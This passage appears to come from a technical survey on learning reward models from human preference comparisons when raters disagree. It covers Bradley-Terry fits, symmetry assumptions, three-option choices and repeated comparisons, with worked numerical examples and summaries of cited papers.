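Suppose the answers differ only in length, and the differences are standard normal. If 70 per cent of raters have β = 1 and 30 per cent have β = −4, the average β is −0.5, which favors short answers. The weights are 0.207 for the majority and 0.091 for the minority. The majority contributes 0.7 × 0.207 × 1 = 0.145 and the minority contributes 0.3 × 0.091 × (−4) = −0.109. The sum is positive, so the fit favors long answers.

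Aouad and colleagues overstate the effect when they conclude that the fit gives no weight to the most decided raters in the limit. The weight does shrink to zero, but a rater's pull on the fit is the weight times β. In the example this pull rises from 0.21 at a strength of 1 to 0.36 at a strength of 4, and it levels off at 1/√(2π), about 0.40. A decided rater therefore has more pull than a hesitant one, despite counting for less per unit of reward. The minority loses because this limit caps its total pull at 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12, however strong its preferences are, while the majority's pull is 0.145.

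Whether such a ceiling is a defect depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, with noiseless choices, an answer's Borda score is its percentile rank within each rater's rewards, averaged over raters. An answer that someone loathes can have the same percentile as one that they mildly dislike. In their Pell Grant example, this harms the low-income students, who have the most at stake. But they also warn that it could be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences, as an average of unbounded rewards does.

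The ceiling doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, if labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, a rater always gains by choosing as though their preferences were stronger than they are. The choices of a rater who exaggerates look exactly like those of a rater who cares more.

### When one reward fits the pooled choices

Pooled choices over several answers contain one clue to disagreement, namely whether any single reward fits them. Pukdee and colleagues give an exact condition. The win probabilities fit a Bradley-Terry model if and only if there is a positive function h such that, for every prompt and every pair of answers that raters have compared,

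P(y beats y′)/P(y′ beats y) = h(x,y)/h(x,y′).

The reward is then ln h. If the condition holds, multiplying the odds around any cycle of answers cancels every h and gives 1, so the log odds sum to zero, as Dong and colleagues require. Conversely, if raters have compared all pairs and the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of three answers, we can take h(x,y) to be the odds of y against one fixed answer.

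Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way to produce data that guarantees the condition. For each prompt, the winning answer comes from one distribution, p₊, and the losing answer comes independently from another, p₋. The reward is ln(p₊/p₋). Suppose a good text generator (p₊) writes answer A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, while a poor one (p₋) writes A 30 per cent of the time and B 70 per cent. Among the pairs that contain both answers, A wins with odds of (0.6 × 0.7) to (0.4 × 0.3), or 3.5 to 1, so the fitted reward difference is ln 3.5. This difference describes the two generators and need not match any person's taste.

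Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking whether the winning and losing answers are independent, and warn that the model may be wrong if, for instance, someone made the winning answer by editing the losing one. This check has limited value for ordinary RLHF data. When a developer draws both answers from the same model and a rater picks the winner, winner and loser are generally dependent even if the rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove only that some independent distribution has the same win probabilities, so dependence alone doesn't show that the model is wrong, and the diagnostic should test the condition on the odds instead.

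When raters disagree, a single Bradley-Terry reward often can't fit their combined choices. Suppose 70 per cent of raters rank A above B above C, with reward gaps of 1, and the other 30 per cent have the reverse order, with gaps of 4. Then A beats B 51.7 per cent of the time, and B beats C equally often. A single reward would imply that A beats C 53.4 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 61.7 per cent. Anyone with enough data can detect this difference.

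A good fit proves much less. If we add to the main example an answer C that every rater finds exactly as good as B, then A beats both B and C 51.7 per cent of the time, B and C tie, and the log odds sum to zero. A reward of 0.069 for A and 0 for B and C fits perfectly, even though A's average reward is 0.5 below that of B and C. In a more extreme case, half the raters hold some reward r and half hold −r. Since σ(d) + σ(−d) = 1, every pair ties, so a constant reward fits even though the two halves disagree on every question.

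When no reward fits the comparisons exactly, more data can only bring the learned reward closer to the best approximation. Pukdee and colleagues simulated this by altering a set of Bradley-Terry probabilities without changing the best-fitting reward. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned reward came close to that target both before and after the change, but the average error in the predicted win probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 for the altered data. Dong and colleagues find that richer features do not solve this problem, because they let the reward model distinguish more answers, which exposes more comparisons that no single reward can reconcile. In their experiments on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest with a feature set of intermediate size.

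One could also try to infer how much raters disagree from the pattern of misfit. Siththaranjan and colleagues use distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a distribution of rewards instead of one number. In one version, each answer has a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, and the win probability is the chance that a draw for one answer exceeds an independent draw for the other. They tested the method on a data set that mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. The answers explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness labels alone, 77% for the harmlessness labels alone, and 53% for the mixture. The method thus detected the mixture without being given the objective behind each label.

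Its estimates of spread still depend on the assumed shape of the distributions and on the assumption that draws are independent. The draws are not independent, because a rater who dislikes long answers will mark down both answers if both are long. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that no consistent M-estimator, which minimises an average loss over the data, can in general recover the variance of raters' reward differences from anonymous comparisons.

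### When the majority agrees with the average

The sign of the average reward difference between answers A and B can be identified under an assumption about how tastes vary. Let m be this average, and write each rater's difference as m + δ. Aouad and colleagues assume symmetry, which for a pair means that δ and −δ have the same distribution. For every group that favors A by some amount more than the average, an equally large group favors A by that much less.

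To prove this, let g(t) = E[σ(t + δ)], which increases with t because σ does. By symmetry E[σ(δ)] = E[σ(−δ)], and since σ(−δ) = 1 − σ(δ), this gives g(0) = 1 − g(0), so g(0) = 1/2. The win probability is g(m), so it exceeds 1/2 when m is positive and falls below 1/2 when m is negative. The majority therefore always prefers the answer with the higher average reward.

The size of m remains unknown. A win probability of 73 per cent could come from raters who all have a difference of 1. It could also come from a symmetric population with an average difference of 2.86, in which half the raters have a difference of 5.86 and half have a difference of −0.14.

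Aouad and colleagues assume that each answer's reward is symmetrically distributed when considered separately, but the proof requires the difference between the two rewards to be symmetric. Suppose raters fall into three equal groups. Compared with the average rater, the first group values A 1 lower and B the same, the second values A the same and B 1 higher, and the third values A 1 higher and B 1 lower. The deviations for each answer are symmetric, with equal shares of −1, 0 and 1, but the deviations of A's reward minus B's are asymmetric, with −1 for two thirds of raters and 2 for the rest. If A's average reward is 0.1 higher than B's, raters choose A only 49 per cent of the time. The result holds if the deviations for all answers are jointly symmetric, as in a random coefficients logit with normally distributed weights, the usual form of that model in economics.

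Siththaranjan and colleagues make the stricter assumption that a rater's deviations are independent and identically distributed across answers. The difference between two such deviations is symmetric, so the usual fit ranks the averages correctly here too. But independence rules out any lasting taste that affects several answers alike, such as a general dislike of long ones.

With symmetry alone, the usual fit can go wrong. In a counterexample from Aouad and colleagues, half the raters give two features the weights (2, −1) and half give them the weights (0, 1). The average is (1, 0), so the second feature should not matter. When the feature differences are independent standard normals, the reweighting formula gives a fitted direction about 13 degrees from the average, and the second feature gets 23 per cent of the weight of the first.

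The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, changes only the loss. The usual fit penalises a reward according to the probability it gives to each recorded choice, whereas the sign estimator counts the recorded choices that contradict the reward's ranking. For each pair, ranking the options as the majority does gives the fewest disagreements. Under symmetry, the average reward ranks every pair this way, so it minimises the count, and any other minimiser must agree with it on almost all the pairs that raters compare. If rewards are weighted sums of features, and the feature differences cover every direction around zero, the ranking determines the direction of the average weights.

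This robustness slows estimation. The error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a standard estimator. Minimising a count of disagreements is also computationally hard in general, so Aouad and colleagues replace the sign function with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training. They avoid the logistic loss because minimising it would give the usual logistic fit.

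The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated raters, or "digital twins", each a language model's imitation of a real person who had answered about 500 interview questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that each person would prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a vector of feature weights to each twin's probabilities and took the mean of the 200 vectors as the truth. With 200,000 simulated choices, the usual fit was 63 degrees away from the true direction and ranked 12 per cent of pairs differently from the true average. The sign estimator was 41 degrees away and ranked 8 per cent differently. When the researchers raised the variance of the raters' weights twelvefold, the errors were 74 and 50 degrees respectively, and the disagreement rates 18 and 11 per cent. The sign estimator also did better than a method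 that uses raters' identifiers to sort them into types.

The weights in this simulation were not constructed to be symmetric, so the result suggests that the method tolerates some asymmetry. It is weaker evidence about sharply divided populations, because a single language model produced all the preferences and two twins' probabilities for the same pair differed by only 10 percentage points on average. An error of 41 degrees is still large.

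In the main example, the sign estimator makes the same mistake as the usual fit. It ranks A first because A wins 51.7 per cent of choices, although B has the higher average reward. The reward difference, A minus B, averages −0.5 across raters. The deviations from this average are 1.5 for 70 per cent of raters and −3.5 for 30 per cent, whereas symmetry would require as many raters at −1.5 as at 1.5. Two groups of equal size would satisfy symmetry for this pair, however far apart their reward differences were. The symmetry assumption is least safe when a large group has little at stake and a small group has a lot, as with the Pell Grant. The asymmetry can't be detected from the win probability, because a symmetric population in which everyone favors A by 0.069 also produces 51.7 per cent.

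## Varying features and a third option

Comparisons of a fixed pair of answers give only one win probability, which many populations of raters could produce. Comparisons of other answers help only if some assumption links the rewards of different answers, such as that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The reward is then r(x,y) = β·ψ(x,y), where ψ(x,y) is the features of an answer, such as its length and formality, and β is, as before, a rater's weights. If the weights follow some unknown distribution across raters and each choice has the usual Gumbel noise, the model is a random coefficients logit. According to *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (Escanciano, 2016), two studies of the American car market introduced this model in 1980, and it is now one of the most common in applied work on choice. The data are still anonymous single comparisons, but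 the developer now knows how the answers in each pair differ.

### What near ties reveal

Suppose the answers differ only in length, and let z be the difference. A rater with weight β prefers the longer answer with probability σ(βz), so the win probability is

P(z) = E[σ(βz)].

The slope of σ at zero is 1/4, so the slope of σ(βz) at z = 0 is β/4. Averaging over raters gives E[β]/4. So near a tie, the win probability changes with length at a rate of one quarter of the mean weight, regardless of how the weights vary around that mean.

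If the majority in the 70/30 example has a weight of 1 and the minority has a weight of −4, the mean weight is −0.5. The last column below is the win probability minus one half, multiplied by 4 and divided by z. This would equal the mean weight if the logistic curve were a straight line.

| Length difference z | Win probability of the longer answer | Implied mean weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.8% | −0.48 |
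| 0.2 | 47.8% | −0.44 |
| 0.4 | 46.9% | −0.31 |
| 0.85 | 50.0% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 51.7% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 66.7% | 0.22 |

When the answers are close in length, all raters are nearly indifferent, and one who cares four times as much shifts the win probability four times as far. As the gap widens, nearly every rater's choice becomes certain, so all raters influence the result about equally, and the share choosing the majority's preferred answer approaches 70 per cent.

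The average reward of an answer is E[β]·ψ(x,y), so a developer needs only the mean weights to compute it. Anonymous pairs therefore identify the average reward in this model, including its sign, without the symmetry assumption behind the sign estimator. The usual Bradley-Terry fit also comes close if the developer trains it on near ties. Its fitted weight in the example is −0.46 when length differences are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1. The weight had the wrong sign in the earlier calculation, where the standard deviation was 1.

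Near ties require many comparisons, though. At z = 0.2, it takes about 2,000 to separate a win probability of 47.8 per cent from an even split by two standard errors, and at z = 0.1 it takes about 6,800. Wide gaps can't replace near ties, because the win probability at a wide gap barely changes with the size of the minority's weight. If that weight were −10 instead of −4, the mean weight would be −2.3, but the win probability at z = 2 would fall only from 61.67 to 61.66 per cent.

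### Mirror-image tastes

Pairs reveal less about how tastes vary around the mean. Because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), the expansion of σ around zero has only odd powers after the constant:

σ(t) = 1/2 + t/4 − t³/48 + t⁵/480 − …

Replacing t with βz and averaging gives

P(z) = 1/2 + E[β]z/4 − E[β³]z³/48 + E[β⁵]z⁵/480 − …

The win probabilities thus determine the mean of β, the mean of its cube and the other odd moments. They contain no term in E[β²], which measures how much tastes vary.

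Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that pairwise choices do not identify the distribution of weights. They use the earlier case of two equal groups with opposite rewards, here with weights b and −b, whose combined choices split evenly on every pair. The ambiguity remains when these groups are part of a larger population. Suppose 40 per cent of raters give length a weight of 2, 30 per cent a weight of 5 and 30 per cent a weight of −5. If the last two groups had a weight of 0 instead, so that they didn't care about length, every win probability would be the same. The ambiguity affects a developer who wants to train separate policies or protect the worst-off group, but not one who wants the average reward, because the mean weight is 0.8 either way.

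Binary comparisons are ambiguous only when some raters' tastes are mirror images of others', so Chidambaram and colleagues go too far in concluding that these comparisons are fundamentally insufficient for learning diverse preferences. Gautier and Kitamura (2011), in *Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models*, analyse pairs without assuming logistic noise. They find that choices determine only the odd part of the taste distribution, which is the difference between the density at a weight vector b and the density at −b. They show that the odd part is enough to identify the distribution if all weight vectors lie on one side of some plane through the origin, which rules out mirror images.

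The same reasoning works with logistic noise. In the 70/30 example, the odd moments imply that the share of raters at 1 exceeds the share at −1 by 0.7, and that the share at −4 exceeds the share at 4 by 0.3. Shares can't be negative, so at least 70 per cent of raters must be at 1 and at least 30 per cent at −4. These add up to 100 per cent, so pairs identify the whole distribution. The plane condition fails here because 1 and −4 have opposite signs, but the argument requires only that no two raters be mirror images of each other.

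With several features, two raters are mirror images if their weights on every feature are opposite. Gautier and Kitamura note that economists can often rule out mirror images because nobody prefers a higher price. In reward learning, it would be enough for every rater to give factual accuracy a positive weight. We can also test for mirror images, because the shares implied by the odd part add up to less than one if some raters have them.

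### How a third option reveals the spread

Now let the rater pick the best of three answers. Two of them have the same features and the third is longer by z. With t = βz, the probability of choosing the longer answer is

P = e^t/(e^t + 2).

Its first derivative with respect to t is P(1 − P), and its second is P(1 − P)(1 − 2P). In a pair, a tie means P = 1/2, and the second derivative is zero. Among three equal options P = 1/3, and it is (1/3)(2/3)(1/3) = 2/27. Averaging over raters gives

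P(z) = 1/3 + (2/9)E[β]z + (1/27)E[β²]z² + …,

so the curvature at zero reveals E[β²].

With three options, a divisive answer can gain more than it loses. If three answers are equally good, each gets a third of the choices. An answer's share can then fall by at most one third among raters who dislike it, but rise by up to two thirds among those who like it. For example, if half the raters raise their reward for one answer by 4 and the other half lower it by 4, that answer still wins 50 per cent of the time in a pair, but its share among three rises from 33 to 49 per cent.

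In the 70/30 population, an answer wins 32.0 per cent of the time when it is longer than the other two by 0.2, and 36.1 per cent when it is shorter by 0.2. The mean of the two shares is 34.1 per cent. Subtracting a third from this mean, multiplying by 27 and dividing by 0.04 gives an estimate of 5.1 for E[β²], whose true value is 5.5. If every rater had a weight of −0.5, E[β²] would be 0.25 and the mean share would be only 33.4 per cent.

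The developer can find the higher moments in the same way, because no derivative of P is zero where P = 1/3. Each derivative is a polynomial in P, and 1/2 is the only rational value of P strictly between 0 and 1 at which any of them is zero. With several features, the developer varies them in different combinations. For example, making an answer both longer and more formal reveals the mean square of the sum of the two weights. Subtracting the mean square of each weight leaves twice the mean of their product, which shows whether raters who like length also tend to like formality.

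Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, prove the general result. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it for reward learning, one choice from each of unlimited raters identifies the distribution of β if the following conditions hold:

- Choices follow the logit formula, given the rater's weights.
- Each choice set has at least three options.
- The features of every option vary over an open set that includes zero.
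- The weights are independent of the features.
- The moments of the weights are finite and grow slowly enough to determine the distribution. (The technical requirement is the Carleman condition.)

The raters need only name the best option, not rank all three.

A fixed advantage for one option, like an added option, can move a tie away from one half. Allen and Rehbeck (2020), in *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models*, note that the derivatives required by Fox and colleagues are nonzero for almost all values of such fixed advantages. Suppose every rater gives the answer shown first a bonus of ln 2. The first of two otherwise equal answers then wins two thirds of the time, and the second derivative is −2/27. An option has the same chance against two equal rivals as against a single rival with a bonus of ln 2. A position bias that all raters share could therefore replace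 the third option, although a bias that varied from rater to rater would add another unknown.

### How far the premises hold

The theorem assumes that the features are known and that the reward is linear in them. A reward model, however, usually learns its features from text as it trains. Chidambaram and colleagues leave extending the theorem to other rewards as an open question. The number of features also matters, because a model with 4,096 features has 4,096 mean weights but about 8.4 million different second moments.

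Only differences between the options matter in the logit formula, so "varying around zero" means that the options must sometimes be nearly alike, with small differences in every direction. This is easy to arrange for prices or travel times, but a developer who asks for a slightly longer answer may also get changes in tone and content. If tastes are bounded, P is an analytic function of the features, so its values over any open range determine its values near zero. In practice, though, data where the options differ widely may reveal little about the average, as the comparison of −4 with −10 shows.

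Logistic noise is hardest to defend for near ties, where the argument relies on it. If raters don't notice small differences and choose at random, the win probability will be flat around a difference of zero, and the developer will infer a mean weight of zero. Two nearly identical answers may also attract or repel a rater for the same passing reason, which would violate the assumption of independent noise. β still combines taste with precision, so even a perfect estimate of E[β] counts careful raters more heavily.

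Independence fails if raters with particular tastes tend to see particular kinds of answers, as happens when answers are not assigned at random. The slope near a tie then reflects only the raters who judged pairs that were nearly tied.

The condition on moments is mild by comparison. Normal and exponential distributions satisfy it, as does any bounded distribution, such as the uniform. Allen and Rehbeck give the lognormal as an exception, since other distributions have the same moments. The proof by moments fails for the lognormal, but choices at larger differences may still distinguish it from those distributions. The average reward can be identified without this condition, because that requires only the first derivative.

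### Doing without logit noise

Even if the noise has an unknown distribution, choices between nearly tied responses can identify the raters' mean weights up to a common factor. Let c be the slope of the choice probability with respect to reward at a tie, and assume that c is not zero and that the noise is independent of the raters' weights. The slope of the win probability is c·E[β_length] for a pair that differs slightly in length, and c·E[β_formality] for a pair that differs slightly in formality. The unknown c cancels from the ratio of these slopes. Knowing the mean weights up to a common factor is usually enough to train a single policy for the average reward.

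Allen and Rehbeck extend this reasoning to moments of every order, if the corresponding derivatives are nonzero. They also allow people to weigh a feature differently in different options, as when a minute on a bus is worse than a minute on a train. To connect the options, they use a symmetry that holds when choices maximise utility. Once we average over the noise, a small rise in option 1's reward changes option 2's share of choices by as much as the same rise in option 2's reward changes option 1's share.

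The approach also requires an assumption about scale. The paper's main theorem gives ratios between moments of the same order, so the analyst must already know one moment of each order to recover the others. If one weight is independent of all the others, knowing the absolute value of its mean is enough, and setting that value to 1 only chooses the unit of reward.

Other results require extreme variation in the features instead of near ties. Gautier and Kitamura assume that the features range over all possible values. Berry and Haile (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Multinomial Choice Demand Models with Heterogeneous Consumers*, also avoid assuming a particular noise distribution, but they need features with a very large range. In theory, if a feature can outweigh every other consideration, the analyst can recover the distribution of those considerations by observing what share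 of people switch at each level of the feature. Text offers few such features; length, for example, could outweigh any error only in an answer too long to be ordinary.

### Why estimation is slow

Even when choices identify the distribution of tastes, learning it can take a lot of data. In the 70/30 population, distinguishing the mean share of 34.1 per cent from a third by two standard errors takes about 16,000 choices among three answers. If the length difference is 0.1 instead of 0.2, it takes about 220,000. A smaller difference makes the approximation more accurate but weakens the signal, and this trade-off gets worse for higher moments.

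Escanciano shows that part of this difficulty is unavoidable. He calls identification of a quantity regular if the Fisher information about it is positive and irregular if that information is zero. Under irregular identification, unlimited data still determine the quantity, but no regular estimator can reach the usual rate, at which four times as much data halves the error.

His criterion is easiest to see for the share of raters who prefer longer answers. This share is the mean, across raters, of a function that is 1 when β is positive and 0 otherwise. Regular identification requires that function to be a weighted combination of the choice probabilities, at different feature values, of a rater with weights β. Any such combination changes smoothly with β because the probabilities do, but the function jumps at zero. The same argument covers the share of raters below any threshold and the quantiles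 of the distribution. It applies with any number of options, so adding a third option doesn't restore the ordinary rate.

The average reward can also fail the test. For the average, the required function is β itself. If tastes are unbounded and the features are bounded, every permitted combination of choice probabilities stays bounded as β grows without limit. The average reward is therefore identified only irregularly if the developer makes no assumption about the shape of the taste distribution.

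Escanciano does not calculate the best possible rate for this model, but he notes that logarithmic rates are common in related problems with measurement error. If the error shrinks in proportion to 1/ln n, halving it requires squaring the sample size, for instance from ten thousand choices to a hundred million. Assuming a shape for the distribution, such as a normal distribution or a few discrete types, generally restores the ordinary rate as long as the data identify its parameters, but the estimates then depend on how accurate the assumed shape is.

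### A test with opposed groups

Chidambaram and colleagues assume discrete types in their algorithm, EM-DPO, which trains one copy of a language model for each type. It alternates between two steps. First, it estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each type, based on how well the copies predict that rater's choices. Then it retrains every copy by DPO on all the choices, weighted by these probabilities, and updates the size of each type.

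In a simulation to test the value of a third option, each rater made one choice from either two or three short descriptions of behaviour, such as "act wild and crazy". The 990 phrases come from a personality test, and each has a score of −1, 0 or 1 on one of five traits. A rater's reward for a phrase is the score times the rater's weight on that trait. Group 1, with 30 per cent of the raters, has weights of 3 on openness, 2 on extraversion and −2.5 on neuroticism. Group 2, also 30 per cent, has the same weights with the signs reversed. Group 3, the remaining 40 per cent, has weights of 2 on conscientiousness and agreeableness.

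The table shows how often the trained models preferred the same phrase as the raters in each group. Where training produced several models, the score is for the one that suited the group best.

| Training | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
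| Separate models, groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option raised accuracy for the two opposed groups by 6.9 and 3.4 percentage points but lowered it for group 3 by 1.7 points. This fits the theory, because no group has tastes opposite to group 3's, so pairs already reveal them. The other two groups' preferences cancel out in the pooled data, which would explain why a single model for everyone predicted group 3 better than either version of EM-DPO. Group 3 did improve on the researchers' other measure, the reward margin, from 0.585 to 0.729. This margin measures how strongly training favors the preferred phrase over the rejected one.

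A choice among three phrases contains more information than a choice between two, so some improvement would be likely even if identification were no different. A simpler method, which sorts raters by the text of their responses before training, gained only 0.7 to 1.6 points from the third option. EM-DPO's larger gains for groups 1 and 2 suggest that the extra information was not the only cause, but its accuracy for these groups remained about 18 points below that of models trained with known groups. The test also doesn't meet the theorem's premise about features, since trait scores of −1, 0 and 1 never produce small differences. It shows that a third option can help when the types are few and sharply opposed. The researchers chose opposed groups because pairs cannot separate them.

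### Correlated rewards without features

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) gives a parallel result that doesn't use features. It gives each answer its own reward and assumes that, across choices by the population, the rewards of all answers follow a joint normal distribution. This model is called the correlated probit, and its correlations show whether people who like one answer tend to like another.

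The probability that answer i beats answer j is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m is the mean of the reward difference and s is its standard deviation. Doubling both m and s leaves this probability unchanged. If all answers have the same mean reward, every pairwise probability is 1/2, regardless of the correlations. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities for n answers, but even after we fix the level and scale of reward, the model has n − 2 more unknowns than probabilities. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that with three or more answers, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations fit the same pairwise probabilities.

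Asking raters to choose the best of three answers removes this ambiguity. Suppose the three answers' rewards have equal means and variances. If the rewards are independent, each answer wins a third of the time. If the second and third rewards have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and none with the first, the first answer wins 38.5 per cent of the time, because the other two tend to appeal to the same people. If the second and third rewards are always the same, the first answer wins half the time.

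The general proof represents the reward differences among three answers as a triangle. The difference between answers 1 and 3 is the sum of the differences between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3, so the three differences can form its sides. Their standard deviations are the lengths of the sides, and their correlations determine the angles. The pairwise probabilities give each mean difference as a multiple of its standard deviation, and the three-way choices then give the angles. The angles fix the triangle's shape but not its size. Triangles for different sets of answers share sides, so setting the size of one determines the size of all the others.

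Because normality leaves only finitely many unknowns, the estimation error shrinks at the usual rate. But the number of choices needed grows with the square of the number of answers, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that this growth is unavoidable. For 1,000 answers and an error of 0.1, that means on the order of 100 million choices, before allowing for constants and rare rankings. Each answer to each prompt counts separately, so a large preference data set would need features to connect the answers.

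The researchers gave a model a user's ranking of four options and tested whether it could predict the user's preference between two others. In one artificial population with equal means and strong correlations, a probit trained on three-way choices predicted 79 per cent correctly, while a logit and a probit trained on pairs both did no better than chance. On real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, three-way data improved the probit by up to about five percentage points over pairs, but the probit rarely beat the simple logit by more than one or two. The researchers attribute this to strong average preferences in these data sets.

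The correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. The logit's best menu of two kinds of sushi was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which tend to please the same people. The probit trained on three-way choices replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion, and more people found a favorite on that menu.

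## Repeated answers from the same rater

A developer who stores a rater's identifier with each choice can see which choices came from the same person. In the simplest case, every rater compares the same two answers twice. A rater who picks A with probability p makes the same choice both times with probability p² + (1 − p)². In the 70/30 population, 61 per cent of the majority, who favor A by 1, repeat their choice, as do 96 per cent of the minority, who favor B by 4. Together they make up 71 per cent of all raters. In the look-alike population, where everyone favors A by 0.069, only 50 per cent of raters repeat their choice, although A wins 51.7 per cent of choices in both populations.

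### What each further answer reveals

The share of raters who choose A both times is E[p²]. Subtracting the square of E[p] gives the variance of p across raters, which is 0.107 in the 70/30 population and zero in the look-alike.

The variance does not identify the average reward. Suppose half the raters favor A by 1.69 and the other half favor B by 1.45. As in the 70/30 population, A wins 51.7 per cent of choices and 71 per cent of raters give the same answer twice. But the average reward now favors A by 0.12, while in the 70/30 population it favors B by 0.5. A third answer from each rater distinguishes the two populations, because A wins all three comparisons for 30 per cent of raters in the new population and 27 per cent in the 70/30 one.

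A rater who chooses A with probability p produces any given sequence of d answers with w wins for A with probability p^w(1 − p)^(d−w). This is a polynomial of degree d in p, so its average over raters depends only on the first d moments, E[p] to E[p^d]. Data from unlimited raters who give d answers each therefore determine these moments and nothing else about the distribution of p.

A rater's reward difference is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), if all raters are equally precise. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, write it as a series:

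ln(p/(1 − p)) = Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

This combines two standard expansions, −ln(1 − p) = Σ p^k/k and −ln p = Σ (1 − p)^k/k. Here p^k is the probability that A wins k times in a row, and (1 − p)^k is the probability that B does. With d answers from each rater, a developer can estimate the first d terms. The table gives the sum of these terms, averaged over the 70/30 population, whose true average is −0.5.

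| Answers per rater | Sum of the available terms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.003 |
| 10 | −0.13 |
| 50 | −0.42 |

The second answer cannot change the sign, because p² − (1 − p)² equals p − (1 − p), which is the same as the first term. The sign becomes correct at five answers. After that the sum approaches −0.5 slowly, because the minority chooses B 98.2 per cent of the time and powers of 0.982 shrink little with each added answer.

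### How many repeats a ranking needs

Aiyer and Shao ask how many repeats it takes to rank several options by average reward when the smallest gap between two averages is Δ. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that all raters have the same known precision, and that a rater's repeated answers are independent. They allow as many raters as necessary.

The obvious method estimates each rater's reward difference by maximum likelihood, within the permitted range of −1 to 1, and averages the estimates. This requires on the order of 1/Δ² repeats. For a rater whose true difference is 1, random variation in the answers can lower the estimate but cannot raise it above 1, so the mean estimate is too low by an amount proportional to 1/√d. Suppose slightly more than a third of raters favor A by 1 and the rest favor B by 1/2. A is slightly better on average, but with too few repeats the downward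 error is larger than A's lead. The method then ranks B first, and adding raters makes this wrong ranking more certain.

The series leads to a better estimator. If A wins W of a rater's d comparisons, the usual estimate is ln(W/(d − W)), which is infinite when A wins them all. Aiyer and Shao replace it with H(W) − H(d − W), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0. With five comparisons, this estimate is 1.08 if the rater picks A four times and 2.28 if the rater picks A every time. Its mean is exactly the sum of the first d terms of the series. If rewards are bounded, the omitted terms shrink exponentially with d, so a number of repeats proportional to ln(1/Δ) is enough.

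No method can improve on this logarithmic growth. Everything observable about d answers depends on polynomials of degree d in p, and the log odds are not a polynomial. Aiyer and Shao construct two populations with the same first d moments and opposite average rewards, as in the example with two answers above. They do this using the points where the best polynomial approximation to the log odds is furthest off.

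The average number of repeats can still stay constant. In a "Russian roulette" version of the estimator, each rater gives a random number of answers. Most raters stop after one or two, a few continue, and the estimator gives the later terms more weight because few raters reach them. In a simulation with five options, sharply opposed raters and a gap of 0.002, simple averaging needed 24,576 repeats and the harmonic estimator needed 12. The roulette estimator used 2.2 on average and at most 12. Its estimates vary more, so it needs more raters.

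Another experiment used votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. The researchers grouped the prompts into 30 clusters and built rewards for five models from the votes in each. With the actual mix of prompts, one comparison per context (a user with a task) was enough to rank the models correctly, given unlimited contexts. This result is limited, though, because the researchers had scaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and with such small differences single comparisons already come close to revealing the average. Repeats became necessary only when the researchers reweighted the clusters so that simple averaging would give the wrong ranking. In that case, with 32 repeats per context, the harmonic estimator recovered the full ranking in 60 per cent of simulations with 100,000 contexts (3.2 million comparisons) and in almost all with a million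 contexts.

The number of answers the harmonic estimator needs also depends on how strong preferences can be. If no rater's difference exceeds 1, each further answer multiplies the bound on the error by about 0.73. If differences can reach 4, as in the 70/30 population, the factor is 0.98, and the same improvement takes about 17 times as many answers.

If rewards can be arbitrarily large, repeated answers cannot solve the problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, and one of its proofs also applies when each rater's answers are linked. If we multiply everyone's rewards in any population by 1,000 and then add enough indifferent raters that the original ones make up one in a thousand, the average reward stays the same, but a sample of 100 raters will probably contain only indifferent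 ones. The same happens to a sample of any size if the multiplier and the number of indifferent raters are large enough. Even knowing each sampled rater's exact rewards would not help, so repeated answers cannot help either.

### Corrections from linked or unanimous answers

The same paper proposes a correction to DPO that needs only two answers from each rater. It starts from an approximation of the win probability:

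P ≈ σ(m) + σ″(m)·V/2,

where m is the average reward difference and V its variance across raters. Standard training ignores the second term. To estimate V, the researchers train a model on pairs of comparisons by the same person to predict the probability that the person chooses specified answers in both. They then apply that model to two copies of one comparison, which gives the variance of p, and divide by σ′(m)² to convert it into a variance of rewards. No rater has to judge the same pair twice, but the prediction for identical comparisons is then an extrapolation.

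In one simulation, 40 options formed a circle, and three types of rater, equal in number, had favorites at positions −10, 0 and 10. Standard DPO favored options around 0, while the corrected version favored those around −10 and 10, which had the highest average reward. The correction fails when tastes are lopsided. In the 70/30 population, it moves the estimate from 0.069 to 0.12, further from the true −0.5, because the variance doesn't show which group has the stronger preferences.

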